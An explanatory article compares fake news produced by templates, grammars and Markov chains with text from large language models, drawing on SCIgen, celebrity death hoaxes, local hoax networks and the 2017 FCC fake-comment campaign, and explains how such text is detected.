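# Fake news made from templates and rules compared with fake news made by large language models

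## How templates, grammars and language models produce text

Fake news is false or misleading text that someone presents as genuine news. Its makers mostly want advertising money or political influence, and publishing more stories, on more sites and under more names, helps them get either. For a long time, software could produce these stories only from sentences and rules that a person had written in advance. Since about 2019, large language models (LLMs) have been able to produce them too. An LLM is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment.

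Templates belong to an older family of methods called rule-based generation, which covers any procedure that produces or alters text by explicit hand-written rules, such as a grammar or a word-swapping routine. A template is a fixed text with slots that a program or user fills from a list. These methods differ from language models largely in what each choice of word depends on. That difference largely explains how varied and coherent the output is and how people detect it.

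### Written by hand, or copied

Before LLMs, people wrote most fake news themselves, without templates or grammars, and other people copied it. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) stated in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that, to the best of their knowledge, most online disinformation at the time was produced manually. This is a specialist judgement rather than a count, but the best-known cases fit it.

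The Macedonian town of Veles became famous in 2016 for its fake news sites about American politics. According to Subramanian's *The Macedonian Teens Who Mastered Fake News* (2017), a site owner named Boris found his first article about Donald Trump online. It falsely claimed that Trump had slapped a man at a rally in North Carolina. Boris copied it word for word onto his site and posted the link on Facebook. *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* (2018), an investigation by OCCRP, a network of organised-crime reporters, found that ultra-partisan American writers were also involved in the Veles sites, including a Republican candidate for Nevada's State Assembly. In Kumanovo, another Macedonian town, a group ran dozens of sites on copied stories, many of them inflammatory and often false. The operators included a trucker, a policeman and a military officer, according to Lead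 Stories' *From Macedonia With Facts* (2025).

Copying is common among news sites of every kind. *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers* (2018) covered 92 news sources, mainstream and otherwise, and found that 67 had copied at least one article nearly word for word or had one copied from them. Because one article was enough to count, the figure does not show much about how heavily any site relied on copying. The study also found that alternative sites rarely changed even the title when they copied from each other. Mainstream outlets copy from news agencies to publish quickly, while conspiracy sites may copy to spread a false story, to confuse people about an event with rival accounts or to earn money from clicks, according to *Tell Me Who Your Friends Are* (2021). That study also maps which sites copy from which, so an unknown site that takes its articles from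 a known conspiracy producer can be treated as suspect before anyone checks its claims.

A copied story takes a few minutes to produce and reads as well as the human-written original, but a search for any one sentence finds every copy. A language model on a fake news site may well have replaced a paid writer or a copy-and-paste routine rather than templates.

### Templates

Take a harmless invented headline: "Oakford council votes to paint every bench purple." To make a template of it, someone marks the replaceable words as slots:

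```
[TOWN] council [VERB] to paint every [OBJECT] [COLOUR]
```

Suppose the lists hold 40 towns, 4 verbs (votes, agrees, decides, plans), 5 objects and 6 colours. A program can then print 40 × 4 × 5 × 6 = 4,800 different headlines. In general, if a template has *k* slots and slot *i* has *n<sub>i</sub>* options, the number of variants is the product

$$N = n_1 \times n_2 \times \cdots \times n_k$$

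because every choice in one slot combines with every choice in all the others. The product grows quickly. Twelve slots with five options each, which is roughly a paragraph with a synonym list behind every important word, give 5<sup>12</sup> variants, or 244,140,625.

The figure of 4,800 headlines is misleading on its own, because every one of them has a council making a decision about paint, with the parts of the sentence in the same order. A synonym slot, such as the verb, changes only the wording, while a name slot moves the same claim to a different town. A slot can add a reason, a witness or a second event only if the template's author has written one and put it on a list. The template behind a mass of fake public comments in 2017 relied on synonym slots, which produce texts that look different but make the same point.

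Exact repeats also appear sooner than you might expect from the total. If the program picks options at random, the odds are better than even that two of the first 82 headlines will be identical, for the same reason that shared birthdays are common in small groups. An operator can prevent this with a few lines of code that track used combinations, but not every operator does.

The program fills each slot without regard to the others, so the author has to make sure that every option fits every other option. If the author adds "hedge" to the list of objects, the program will produce some headlines about a council painting hedges. Authors therefore tend to choose bland, interchangeable words. The words outside the slots never change, so anyone who searches for "to paint every" will find every headline made from the template, and anyone who compares a handful of them can see where the slots are.

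### Grammars and SCIgen

A context-free grammar goes one step further than a template by letting the blanks contain further blanks. It consists of rules, each of which replaces one placeholder with a string of words, other placeholders, or both. Here is a small one for the same headline, where a vertical bar means "or":

```
HEADLINE → BODY votes to ACTION
BODY     → Oakford council | Oakford school board
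ACTION   → paint every THING COLOUR | rename every THING
THING    → bench | bus stop | THING near a THING
COLOUR   → purple | orange
```

The program starts from HEADLINE and keeps replacing placeholders, choosing at random among the options, until only ordinary words remain:

1. BODY votes to ACTION
2. Oakford council votes to ACTION
3. Oakford council votes to paint every THING COLOUR
4. Oakford council votes to paint every THING near a THING COLOUR
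5. Oakford council votes to paint every bench near a bus stop purple

A template is a grammar with one rule for the sentence and one list per slot. The number of texts a grammar can produce is found by multiplying the options for each part of a rule and adding the totals for its alternatives. Without the third option for THING, these rules yield 2 × (2 × 2 + 2) = 12 headlines. Allowing one use of "THING near a THING" raises the total to 36, and allowing any number of uses makes it unlimited, since THING can contain itself. The headlines vary a little in structure as well as vocabulary, with some about painting and others about renaming.

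A grammar is "context-free" if each rule applies wherever its placeholder appears, regardless of the surrounding words (*Grammars for Generative Art (Part I)*, 2008). In a probabilistic grammar, each option also has a probability, and the options for any one placeholder sum to 1. Some choices of probability can keep the program from ever finishing. *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*, by Labbé, Labbé and Portet, gives the example of a placeholder that turns into two copies of itself with probability 2/3 and stops with probability 1/3. If *q* is the chance that the process ever ends, then *q* = 1/3 + (2/3)*q*². The smaller root, 1/2, is the correct value of *q*, so half the time the program would never stop.

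The best-documented grammar in actual use is SCIgen, a 2005 program that produces nonsense computer science papers complete with graphs, figures and citations. Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jeremy Stribling, Dan Aguayo and Max Krohn, wrote it in a week or two between class projects, according to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*. Krohn had earlier built a high-school essay generator on the same principle. The students wanted revenge on conferences with low standards that kept emailing them invitations. The program's web page, MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*, gives the aim as "to maximize amusement, rather than coherence".

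SCIgen's grammar has about 3,000 rules. Nguyen and Labbé reproduce one of them in *Detecting Automatically Generated Sentences with Grammatical Structure Similarity*. It builds a phrase from the frame "a novel SYSTEM for the ACT" (placeholder names shortened). SYSTEM can become "framework", "heuristic" or "system". ACT can become an activity followed by a THING, such as "analysis of" followed by "gigabit switches". The rule can therefore produce "a novel system for the analysis of gigabit switches", which is good English and could pass for the topic of a real paper.

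A context-free grammar keeps no record of earlier choices, so after a sentence that mentions gigabit switches, the program chooses the next one without regard to it. The stated aim of one SCIgen paper that reached a 2013 conference in China was to disprove that "spreadsheets can be made knowledge-based, empathic, and compact".

Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy (2010), in *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text*, found a way to measure this failure without understanding a word of the papers. They reasoned that a real paper keeps using the words of its title and abstract, returns to a small set of favourite terms and discusses the works it cites. Each of these became a score. The first was

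$$s_1 = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} m_B(a)}{|B|}$$

where *A* is the set of keywords in the title and abstract, *B* is the list of all keywords in the rest of the paper with repeats included, and *m<sub>B</sub>(a)* is how often keyword *a* occurs in *B*. In plain terms, it is the share of the body's keywords that the title and abstract had announced. They then classified each paper by the three papers with the most similar scores. Of 100 SCIgen papers and 100 human ones, the method got two wrong, both of them human. One was by the mathematician Peter Scholze, who later won a Fields Medal. Its very short abstract and many formulas had pulled its scores down. Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy admitted that a better generator could beat the test simply by favouring words it had already used. SCIgen did not do that.

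Its sentence structures give it away as well. Nguyen and Labbé stripped the words out of sentences, kept only the tree of grammatical parts, and scored two sentences *A* and *B* by how much of their trees overlapped:

$$\mathrm{GSS}(A,B) = \frac{2N_{AB}}{N_A + N_B}$$

Here *N<sub>A</sub>* and *N<sub>B</sub>* are the numbers of nodes in the two trees and *N<sub>AB</sub>* is the number in the largest part they share, so identical structures score 1. More than half of SCIgen's sentences scored above 0.9 against a collection of other machine-made sentences. Under 2% of sentences in genuine papers did, and many of those were standard phrases in scientific writing, such as the one introducing the structure of the paper. Doubling the collection from 160 sample papers to 320 raised the number of distinct trees from 14,800 to 26,900 but barely raised the match rate, because most of the new trees differed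 very little from existing ones.

People still published the papers. The students sent two to the 2005 World Multiconference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics, which rejected one and accepted the other as a "non-reviewed" paper. Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, later found SCIgen papers in more than 30 sets of conference proceedings from 2008 to 2013. In February 2014, the publishers Springer and IEEE were removing over 120 of them, according to Scientific American's *Publishers Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers*. Springer confirmed that its 16 papers had been peer reviewed. Labbé did not know why anyone had submitted the papers, or whether the named authors were aware of them.

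In a later search, Cabanac and Labbé (2021) identified 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers, as reported in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*. The publishers had formally retracted 12 and silently removed 34. The other 197 were still available without any warning, some of them for sale. By January 2025 the count had passed 280, according to *Problematic Paper Screener* (Cabanac, 2025).

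Cabanac and Labbé put the rate of generated papers at 75 per million in information and computing sciences, which is low for a free program that anyone can run with one click. The papers that were published still show how little a text needs to get through when nobody reads it closely. Later searches used a simple method. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022) describes searching the literature for strings of words that appear whole in the grammar, such as "though many skeptics said it couldn't be done". This works because even a grammar with 3,000 rules contains fixed text that can be searched for.

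### From Markov chains to language models

Other programs use no hand-written sentences and instead learn patterns from existing text. The simplest is the Markov chain, which picks each word based only on the last few. In 1984, a program at Bell Labs posted to net.singles, a discussion group on the early network Usenet, under the name Mark V. Shaney. It had listed every three-word sequence in earlier posts. To choose each new word, it took the last two words of its own text, found every place where that pair occurred in those posts, and copied the word that came next in one of them, chosen at random. Its posts drifted from Ronald Reagan to steamed dumplings within a few lines, but some readers still thought the author was a real, if troubled, person.

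Such a program calculates its probabilities from counts of word sequences. Labbé and colleagues give the example of Tony Blair's speeches, which contain "majority of" 246 times and "majority of people" 69 times. A program imitating Blair therefore writes "people" after "majority of" with probability 69/246, or about 0.28. Basing each word on more of the preceding words would make the text more coherent, but most longer sequences occur once or never, which is too few to estimate probabilities from.

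Markov text is better than grammar text at fooling software but worse at fooling people. When Labbé and colleagues grouped texts by vocabulary, imitation Obama speeches from a Markov chain landed among the real ones, while papers from SCIgen, which uses a grammar, formed their own cluster, as if one author had written them all. Yet the Markov text looks wrong to a human reader at once.

A language model also predicts the next word from the earlier ones, but it has no short fixed window of two or three words and does not rely on counting exact matches. The probability of a whole text *x* of *T* words is

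$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

that is, the probability of the first word, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) A neural network computes each of these factors. Because it has learned from a great many similar sentences, it can give a sensible probability to a word in a context that nobody has ever written before.

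In the same notation, every fixed word in a template has probability 1, and a word in a slot has probability 1/*n<sub>i</sub>* regardless of the words around it. In a grammar, the choice depends only on the placeholder. In a language model, the word "purple" in the headline can affect the third paragraph, where a resident complains about the colour.

The program turns the model's probabilities into words by sampling. For example, after "Oakford council votes to paint every bench", the model might give "green" a probability of 0.40, "blue" 0.25, "white" 0.20, "purple" 0.10, and all other words together 0.05. The program draws one word at random in those proportions, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again. In open-ended writing, always aiming for the most likely text tends to produce dull, repetitive prose. Drawing from the full list sooner or later produces an absurd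 word, and the rest of the text has to build on it. Zellers and colleagues used a common compromise called top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable words, just enough for their combined probability to reach a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the program would keep the four colours and discard the rest.

Random draws make exact repetition very unlikely. If each word of a 400-word article had a probability of 0.3, the chance of getting that same article again would be around 1 in 10<sup>209</sup>. But the articles may still be similar in the ways that matter, because the model gives typical phrasing a higher probability. A hundred articles from one set of instructions may give the same two reasons in the same order.

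Those instructions are the prompt, which consists of the directions and source text that a user gives the model. The prompt functions as additional earlier text. If *c* stands for the prompt, each factor becomes *p*(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *c*, *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>), so everything the model writes depends on it. Grover, a research model from 2019, could generate a whole article from a headline alone. Later models have had further training to follow instructions in ordinary language, so a user can ask for the story of the purple benches in the style of a local paper, with a quotation from an annoyed resident. The model will invent the resident, whom a template's author would have had to make up by hand.

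Language models have no fixed text for a search to find, except when there is a prompt leak. This happens when a user pastes in part of the prompt, or a remark by the model about its task, along with the article. Cabanac counted more than 70 scientific papers containing leftovers from the chatbot ChatGPT, such as the label of its "Regenerate Response" button. That search catches only people who did not read what they were publishing, and he considers such cases a tiny fraction of the total.

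### Five measures for comparing the methods

Lexical diversity is how varied the words are across a set of texts. One measure is the number of different words in every 10,000. Labbé and colleagues found 1,539 for SCIgen and 2,178 for real computer science papers. A generator of fake grant proposals scored only 603. Another measure, better suited to short texts, is the number of word sequences that two texts share.

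Content diversity is the number of different messages in a set of texts. It is usually measured by semantic similarity, which is how close two texts are in meaning, regardless of wording. A synonym template with 244 million variants has a content diversity of one, because all the variants mean the same thing. A language model can produce more varied content if its user asks for different arguments or supplies different source material, but it can also reword a single message as the template does, in smoother prose.

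Realism is how hard it is for a reader to tell a fabricated text from a genuine one. Researchers either ask people to guess which is which or ask for ratings. Zellers and colleagues asked, "Does the article read like it comes from a trustworthy source?" The answers depend on who is reading and how carefully. Some conference organisers accepted SCIgen's papers, but an attentive specialist would quickly recognise them as fake. Detectors, which are programs that classify text, provide a separate test. Their results can differ completely from human readers' judgments, as they did with the Markov chains.

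Persuasiveness is how much reading a text shifts agreement with its claim. Experimenters measure it by showing the text to some people and not to others, then comparing how many in each group agree. It is different from realism, though the two are easy to confuse. A reader may think the story about the benches is genuine without forming an opinion on benches, and someone who suspects that a political story is fake may still become slightly more hostile to its target.

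The last measure, cost, has two parts: the work of setting a method up, *F*, and the time and money each further text takes, *c*. For *n* texts the average is *F*/*n* + *c*. Copying has almost no *F* and a small *c*, as long as there is something worth copying. A hand-written article has a large *c*. A template or grammar has a *c* near zero once it exists, but its author must repeat much of the setup work for each new kind of story. Changing the subject within the same kind of text takes less work. The physics version of SCIgen, for example, kept the sentence structures and replaced part of the vocabulary. With an existing language model, *F* for a new story is the time it takes to write a different prompt, and *c* is the computing bill plus the operator's time checking the result. The leftovers that Cabanac found suggest that operators sometimes don't check at all.

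## Celebrity death hoaxes and other fill-in-the-name news stories

Fake a Wish is a website that publishes hoax news stories made from templates. A visitor only has to enter a name and pick a story, and the site displays a short report from "Global Associated News" with the name in every slot. A disclaimer in tiny type at the bottom of the page states that the story is fake. According to E! News (2010), most false reports of celebrity deaths in 2010 came from this operation.

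The site's owner, Atlanta web entrepreneur Rich Hoover, told E! News that it "started off as a practical joke machine seven years ago". E! News first published the interview in December 2010, so the site dates from about 2003. Snopes' *Why Are Online Death Hoaxes so Popular?* places the interview in 2012, the year E! News reprinted it, which would date the site to 2005.

Hoover said that private individuals named in the stories sent him hate mail and legal threats, while celebrities never seemed to complain. He therefore set up Global Associated News as a front for spreading rumours about stars, which brought visitors to his other entertainment sites. Only two famous people, the American football player Michael Vick and Google co-founder Sergey Brin, had threatened to sue him by then. Brin did so after someone put his name into a story about a masturbation championship.

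### One death for everybody

Hoover's death stories followed a formula in which the celebrity died in a faraway place, in an accident that never involved drugs, alcohol or suicide. Crikey (2009) reported that he picked New Zealand because he had admired it during a golf broadcast. In the stories, Tom Hanks fell from the country's Kauri Cliffs in November 2006, Tom Cruise in October 2008, Jeff Goldblum and Natalie Portman in June 2009, and the comedy actor Zach Braff later that year.

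Very little of the text was about the person who had supposedly died. Cluley (2013), in *Wow. Mickey Rourke has died snowboarding, just like Sylvester Stallone*, reproduced the Swiss version of the story, in which Rourke loses control of his snowboard and hits a tree while on holiday in Zermatt with family and friends. The longest paragraph describes the resort, including its car-free streets and heavy snowfall, and stays the same whichever name is used. Chelagat (2012) had quoted the same sentences from a story about Eddie Murphy six months earlier. Cluley, a computer security writer, entered his own name and got a story reporting his death.

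Users supplied only the name, so the program must have filled in the date, but it didn't change the time of death. In the New Zealand story about the actor Tony Danza, which International Business Times (2012) quoted, the fall happens at about 4:30 a.m., "UTC/GMT +12", which is New Zealand time. In a version that Snopes collected, the actor Jackie Chan falls from a mountain in Austria in June 2013. The mountain, the police force and the height of the fall are different, but the accident still happens at 4:30 a.m. New Zealand time. Hoover, or whoever adapted the story, had apparently copied the older text and overlooked the time zone.

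The Goldblum hoax started as a joke between friends. On 25 June 2009, as rumours spread that Michael Jackson was dead, a Scottish blogger named John Skelton made a Goldblum story with Fake a Wish and tweeted the link with the words "Looks like Jeff Goldblum is dead too". He later wrote that he had wanted to trick two people. The Next Web's *I 'killed' Jeff Goldblum, confesses blogger* (2009) confirmed that he was the first to tweet about Goldblum's supposed death that day, and noted that the page contained several grammatical errors as well as the disclaimer.

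Neither stopped the story from reaching Australian television, where the entertainment presenter Richard Wilkins announced it live. Mumbrella's *Richard Wilkins on why he reported the death of Jeff Goldblum* reports that the programme had dropped its advertising breaks because of Jackson's death, so the presenters had to make instant decisions, and a colleague handed Wilkins the news on a piece of paper. His viewers could not see the web page or its disclaimer. According to E! News, Goldblum told a talk show years later that he needed a couple of hours to correct the report, and that his mother was leaving messages on his answering machine in the meantime.

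Earlier exposure gave little protection against later hoaxes, as Eddie Murphy's case shows. In December 2010, Murphy and Owen Wilson were falsely reported dead on the same day, in what Mediaite's *Un-Breaking* called the exact same article. NBC Washington reported that the "Home" link on the Wilson page led to Fake a Wish itself. Yet the snowboarding story circulated again in July 2012, and TheGrio's *Twitter falsely reports Eddie Murphy died…again* (2012) counted it as Murphy's fifth death hoax on Twitter.

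### Changing the town or the country

From early 2016, an anonymous network of sites used the same method with place names. BuzzFeed News found more than 750 fake stories on at least 43 of these sites. About two thirds of the stories used one of two ideas. In 342, a celebrity was moving to a particular town, and in another 152, a well-known film was getting a sequel there. The sites had names like those of local television stations, such as kspm33.com, and often differed only in name and colours.

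The longest-lasting of the film stories was a casting call for Star Wars. In a 2016 version that Snopes quoted, the desert near Las Vegas was to represent the dry planet Jakku, and Nevada's incentives for film companies had helped attract the production. The author later removed details like these, which might not fit another town. Schenk (2017), in *Fake News*, printed the later template under the headline "New Star Wars Movie Filming Near [Town], [State], Large Number of Extras Needed". Its body uses the town's name five times, but the filming location is "undisclosed" and stands for "a previously unknown planet", so any landscape will do.

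Another hoax was written less carefully. In January 2017 a site called USA Television began reporting that President Trump had abolished visas for visitors from one country after another. Greenberg (2017), in *Fake news dangles visa-free travel for Ghana/Malawi*, found that the Ghana and Malawi articles were identical except for the country's name. The Ghana article said that Trump had signed an order "to allow all Ghana nationals travel to the United States without visas", and the Malawi article replaced "Ghana" with "Malawi". The phrase needs an adjective, such as "Ghanaian", but the template was filled in with the names of countries.

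The visa story was also predictable. In another article headed *Fake News* (2017), Schenk, a co-founder of Lead Stories, wrote that versions for Cuba, Russia, Botswana or North Korea were probably only a matter of time. By mid-February, FactCheck.org's *Bogus Visa Waiver Stories* (2017) had listed 20 countries, including Russia and Botswana. The story was still circulating in May, with versions naming Lithuania and the Philippines, according to Associated Press' *5 Fake News Stories That Did NOT Happen This Week* (2017).

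These stories did not need to become famous. A casting call for one town interests mostly the people who live there, and the network could publish another for the next town. BuzzFeed News found that the moving and filming hoaxes regularly drew tens of thousands of Facebook interactions (likes, shares and comments) without becoming a national sensation.

The network's best-known story, published in July 2016, reported that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump for president. Soon afterwards a sister site ran the same article with Hillary Clinton's name instead. The Trump version drew over 100,000 interactions and the Clinton version over 200,000. In September an unrelated site, Ending the Fed, published the Trump story under the same headline and got nearly a million. Since the headline had not changed, the difference must have come largely from timing and from who shared the story.

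### Fixed pages and fixed headlines

Unlike Fake a Wish, prank-news sites, which were popular in 2016 and 2017, had visitors write the story and provided a page that looked like news. Reisinger (2017) reports in *Fake News Sites Are Targeting More Small Businesses With Viral Stories* that BuzzFeed found fewer than 30 such sites, with more than 3,000 articles and 13 million Facebook interactions in a year. That is an average of roughly 4,300 interactions per article, although a few popular articles probably account for much of the total.

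User-written stories could do more damage because they could name a private person or a local business and give details that no general template would contain. One falsely accused a London restaurant, Karri Twist, of selling human meat. Its trade fell by half, and the owner had to cut her staff's hours. Other user-written stories had very little detail. *Story about Checkers shooting came from fake news generating website* (Gillin, 2017) examined a two-sentence post claiming that a restaurant manager had killed ten employees "because they was stealing money". Facebook users had shared it almost 2,700 times.

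Other hoaxers reused the same headline and put little effort into the rest of the story. Snopes' *No, Another Celebrity Didn't Die and Leave A Fortune to Trump* (2020) describes a self-declared satire site, Conservative Tears, which ran stories claiming that a celebrity had died and helped Trump, usually by leaving a fortune to his re-election campaign. The stories named Bill Murray, Ringo Starr and Tom Hanks. Readers asked Snopes about the version naming Alex Trebek, the host of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, who really did have cancer.

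By December 2022 some death hoaxes had no story behind the headline. In *Lead Stories Uncovers Network of Cambodian Websites Pushing Death Hoaxes On Facebook*, Thompson found the names and pictures of at least 55 celebrities in posts that led to more than 50 websites. The headlines often broke off just before the news, as in "his family confirmed that...". The websites showed the same photograph, sometimes the headline repeated several times, and a pop-up prompting visitors to install a fake software update meant to infect their computers. Thompson traced 16 of the sites to one young man in Cambodia and others to several more people there.

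Automated accounts posted the links in Facebook groups, and nobody seems to have checked the output. One headline announced "the very sad news of Talented Actor , along with a tearful farewell", with a gap where Bruce Willis's name belonged. Another contained the typo "Wxtremely", which then appeared on four websites and in the automated posts.

### Why the stories spread, and why they were easy to debunk

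A death or a film shoot fits in a headline, and the prank sites relied on people on social media often reacting after seeing only a headline and picture. Snopes describes a page falsely reporting the death of the actor William H. Macy that looked genuine for several seconds, long enough for people to share it, and then revealed that it was a joke. The founders of a similar site, Nipsys News, told the American Press Institute that they had tested several delays on a focus group and settled on seven seconds. They thought a believable title and picture could make a story hard to recognise as fake before anyone visited the site. One of the site's hoaxes, about raising the American drinking age to 25, got over nine million page views by one count.

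Hoax sites made their stories believable largely by copying the look of real news outlets, which may have reduced the need for good writing. Digiday's *How celebrity death hoaxes power fake news* mentions sites with names such as Msmbc.co and Nbctoday.co, which made their money from advertising. In April 2018, a page designed to look like CNN announced the death of former First Lady Barbara Bush a day before she died. *Newest Site From 'Ghana' Fake News Network Copies Christopher Blair's Footer* (Schenk, 2018) reports that the page received 2.3 million interactions on Facebook.

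Such totals measure attention better than belief. Snopes cites a 2019 paper from the University of Melbourne on how people respond to false death reports. Some mourn in public, while others comment on the hoax to show that they know better, and both responses help it spread.

Kim LaCapria of Snopes told BuzzFeed News that people were likely to wonder who would bother to make up a hoax about their tiny neighbourhood. Another advantage of local hoaxes was that hardly anyone saw more than one. Silverman's *5 ways fake news websites are evolving* describes hoaxers who wrote one story about a terrorist attack, changed the city, and posted each copy in that city's Facebook groups, so a Chicago resident would see only the Chicago version.

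The repetition was obvious to anyone who compared several copies. One morning in March 2016, Snopes found about 25 emails asking about different celebrities moving to different towns, and it answered them all with a single article. The head of the tourist office in Hot Springs, Arkansas, grew suspicious of a report that Clint Eastwood was moving there when he saw that the same site had also reported that Katy Perry was moving to Texas. Schenk advised searching for part of the title, without the place or the celebrity's name, to find the other versions.

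Many of the claims were also easy to refute. Chan posted a new photograph of himself with the date. The director Rian Johnson denied all the Star Wars rumours in one tweet, and American embassies denied the visa story. But a denial cannot reach everyone who saw the original, and the next version needed only a new name. Journalists already knew the Kauri Cliffs story in 2009, but it still fooled people in 2012 when it was told about Robert Duvall, as Snopes recorded.

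### Death hoaxes since AI

Jackie Chan has been the subject of death hoaxes made by both methods. A 2013 story, citing an unnamed police source, said he had died in a fall on a remote mountain in Austria. Twelve years later, a Facebook picture of him lying on a bed holding a stuffed panda convinced thousands of users that he was dead, according to Newsday (2025). Alex Mahadevan of the journalism organisation Poynter gave the picture as an example of what AI makes easy. Unlike the 2013 story, it gave people something that looked like direct evidence.

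A language model can fill a written hoax with details of the victim's films, marriages and illnesses, even if the user doesn't know them. Hoover's text had to suit anybody, so he filled space with facts about a ski resort. Newsday reported that AI tools make it easy to produce fake obituaries in large numbers. Walter Scheirer, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame who has written a history of internet fakes, said that much of the hoax content is now AI-generated, but neither he nor Newsday gave a count. The Chan case is little evidence of the quality of AI-written obituaries, because the picture was what persuaded people.

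The choice of victim has changed less. Scheirer thought hoaxers had returned to Chan partly because he was 71, which made his death easier to believe. Conservative Tears had already used the same reasoning to choose Trebek, without AI. The money still comes mainly from advertising, although some hoaxers build a large following and then sell the account. Scheirer doubted that most hoaxers make more than a few thousand dollars. Templates already produced the text for almost nothing, so cheaper writing is unlikely to have transformed the business.

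Mahadevan said that one person with AI can now turn a celebrity hoax into a massive internet event, but Skelton did roughly that in 2009 with a form and a tweet. AI makes more of a difference to fact-checkers than to hoaxers. Fact-checkers could once search for the repeated phrase "Kauri Cliffs" and find all the celebrities named in earlier versions of the hoax. AI-written obituaries may share no such phrase, so fact-checkers may have to check each one separately, though a living celebrity can still disprove the story with a photograph.

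## Fake public comments: a synonym template in 2017 and GPT-2 in 2019

A template can produce text without leaving a phrase like "Kauri Cliffs" for people to search for. In 2017, someone used one to write about 1.3 million comments to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, and hardly any two were identical. In 2019, Weiss used a small language model to write 1,001 comments to another federal agency, an experiment he describes in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*. Although these were comments rather than news stories, they allow a fairly direct comparison because both sets were submitted through the same kind of web form.

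Before a US federal agency finalizes a rule, it generally has to invite public comments and consider the relevant ones. Comments are not votes, and no single comment obliges the agency to do anything. It can disregard duplicates, nonsense and comments clearly filed under a false name. In 2017 the FCC proposed repealing the net neutrality rules. According to Arbel's *New York Attorney General* (2021), these barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies more for faster speeds to consumers. The FCC received over 22 million comments and voted three to two for repeal that December.

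### One sentence in 6,561 versions

In an analysis on the technology site HackerNoon, Jeff Kao (2017) found a large group of comments in favour of repeal. Each comment was different, but they all had the same tone and made the same points in slightly stilted English. When he lined up their sentences, he saw the template's synonym slots, apparently filled by a mail merge, the kind of program that puts names on form letters.

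Weiss later worked out the arithmetic for one of the sentences. He divided it into eight components with three options each, the first being "I strongly", "I want to" or "I'd like to". That gives

$$3^8 = 6{,}561$$

versions of the sentence. Two such sentences in a row give 6,561², or 43,046,721, which is nearly twice the number of comments the FCC received from everybody.

Even with 43 million versions, random selection would have produced repeats. If a program draws *n* texts at random from *N* equally likely versions, it should produce about *n*²/(2*N*) identical pairs and *n*³/(6*N*²) identical triples. For 1.3 million comments and 43 million versions, that is roughly 20,000 pairs and 200 triples. Kao found some comments that appeared twice but none that appeared three times. Either the program kept some track of what it had used, or the full template had many more versions, probably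 at least several hundred million. A third sentence of the same kind would bring the total to 282 billion, which is more than enough.

### Exact matching and clustering by meaning

Kao began by counting duplicates with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. Identical texts always produce the same string, so a computer can count matching strings instead of comparing every comment with every other. But changing a single comma produces a completely different string. The count left Kao with 2,955,182 distinct texts. Over 40% of them came from the template, because nearly every comment it generated was worded differently and so produced a different string.

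He then compared the comments by meaning. Language software can represent each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers calculated so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Kao gave each comment the average of its words' vectors:

$$v(d) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v(w_i)$$

where *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w<sub>m</sub>* are the words of comment *d*. Suppose one Oakford resident writes "I urge the council to paint the benches" and another writes "I ask the board to paint the seats". Their hashes have nothing useful in common. But five of the eight words match and the other three have similar vectors, so the two averages are close together.

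A clustering program grouped the comments whose averages were close. For part of this work, Kao scaled every vector to length 1 and measured the straight-line distance between vectors. The square of that distance is 2 − 2cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the vectors, so two comments count as similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. He ended up with almost 150 clusters, ranging in size from dozens of comments to millions.

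Averaging ignores word order, and opposites such as "support" and "oppose" often appear in similar contexts, so a comment in favour of a policy can land near one against it. A cluster is therefore only a reason to look more closely. Kao did so with regular expressions, search patterns that can include alternatives, and matched up the interchangeable words across the comments. He thought anyone who saw five of these comments side by side would notice something fishy, but they were scattered among 22 million.

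### Duplicates, form letters and stolen names

After Kao set aside the duplicates and clusters, fewer than 800,000 comments remained, under 4% of the total. He read 1,000 of them at random, and three clearly supported repeal. That puts support for keeping the rules at 99.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.12% to 99.90%. The figure applies only to people who wrote their own comments, and they may not have been typical of all commenters or of Americans in general. Kao disclosed that he had clerked for an FCC commissioner who championed net neutrality.

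Weiss misread these results. Citing Kao, he attributes more than 21 million of the comments, or 96%, to search-and-replace techniques, which is roughly what remains after subtracting 800,000 from 22 million. But Kao traced only 1.3 million comments, about 6%, to the synonym template. Most of the others were exact duplicates or slightly altered form letters. Advocacy groups routinely write letters for their supporters to send, and each supporter who sends one is expressing a real opinion. Kao wrote that each campaign would need its own investigation and that he had seen suspicious ones on all sides. Weiss also put the comments in favour of repeal at about 17 million, double Kao's estimate of 8.6 million.

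Text analysis could not show whether the people named on the comments had agreed to send them. New York Attorney General Letitia James investigated that question and reported in May 2021 that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

Internet providers had paid for nearly half of the fakes. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that Broadband for America, a coalition of major providers and trade groups, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments. It hired six lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketing. These companies were supposed to attract real comments with prizes such as gift cards, but they made up the responses and attached real people's names without permission. The campaign cost about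 50 cents per fake comment, and since the text cost almost nothing, the money presumably paid for names and delivery.

Three of these companies, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. James criticised the broadband companies for ignoring warning signs but found no evidence that they knew directly about the fraud. Law&Crime quotes her as saying that her office had "not found that these parties violated New York law".

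On the other side, a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of the fake comments, supporting net neutrality, in an even simpler operation.

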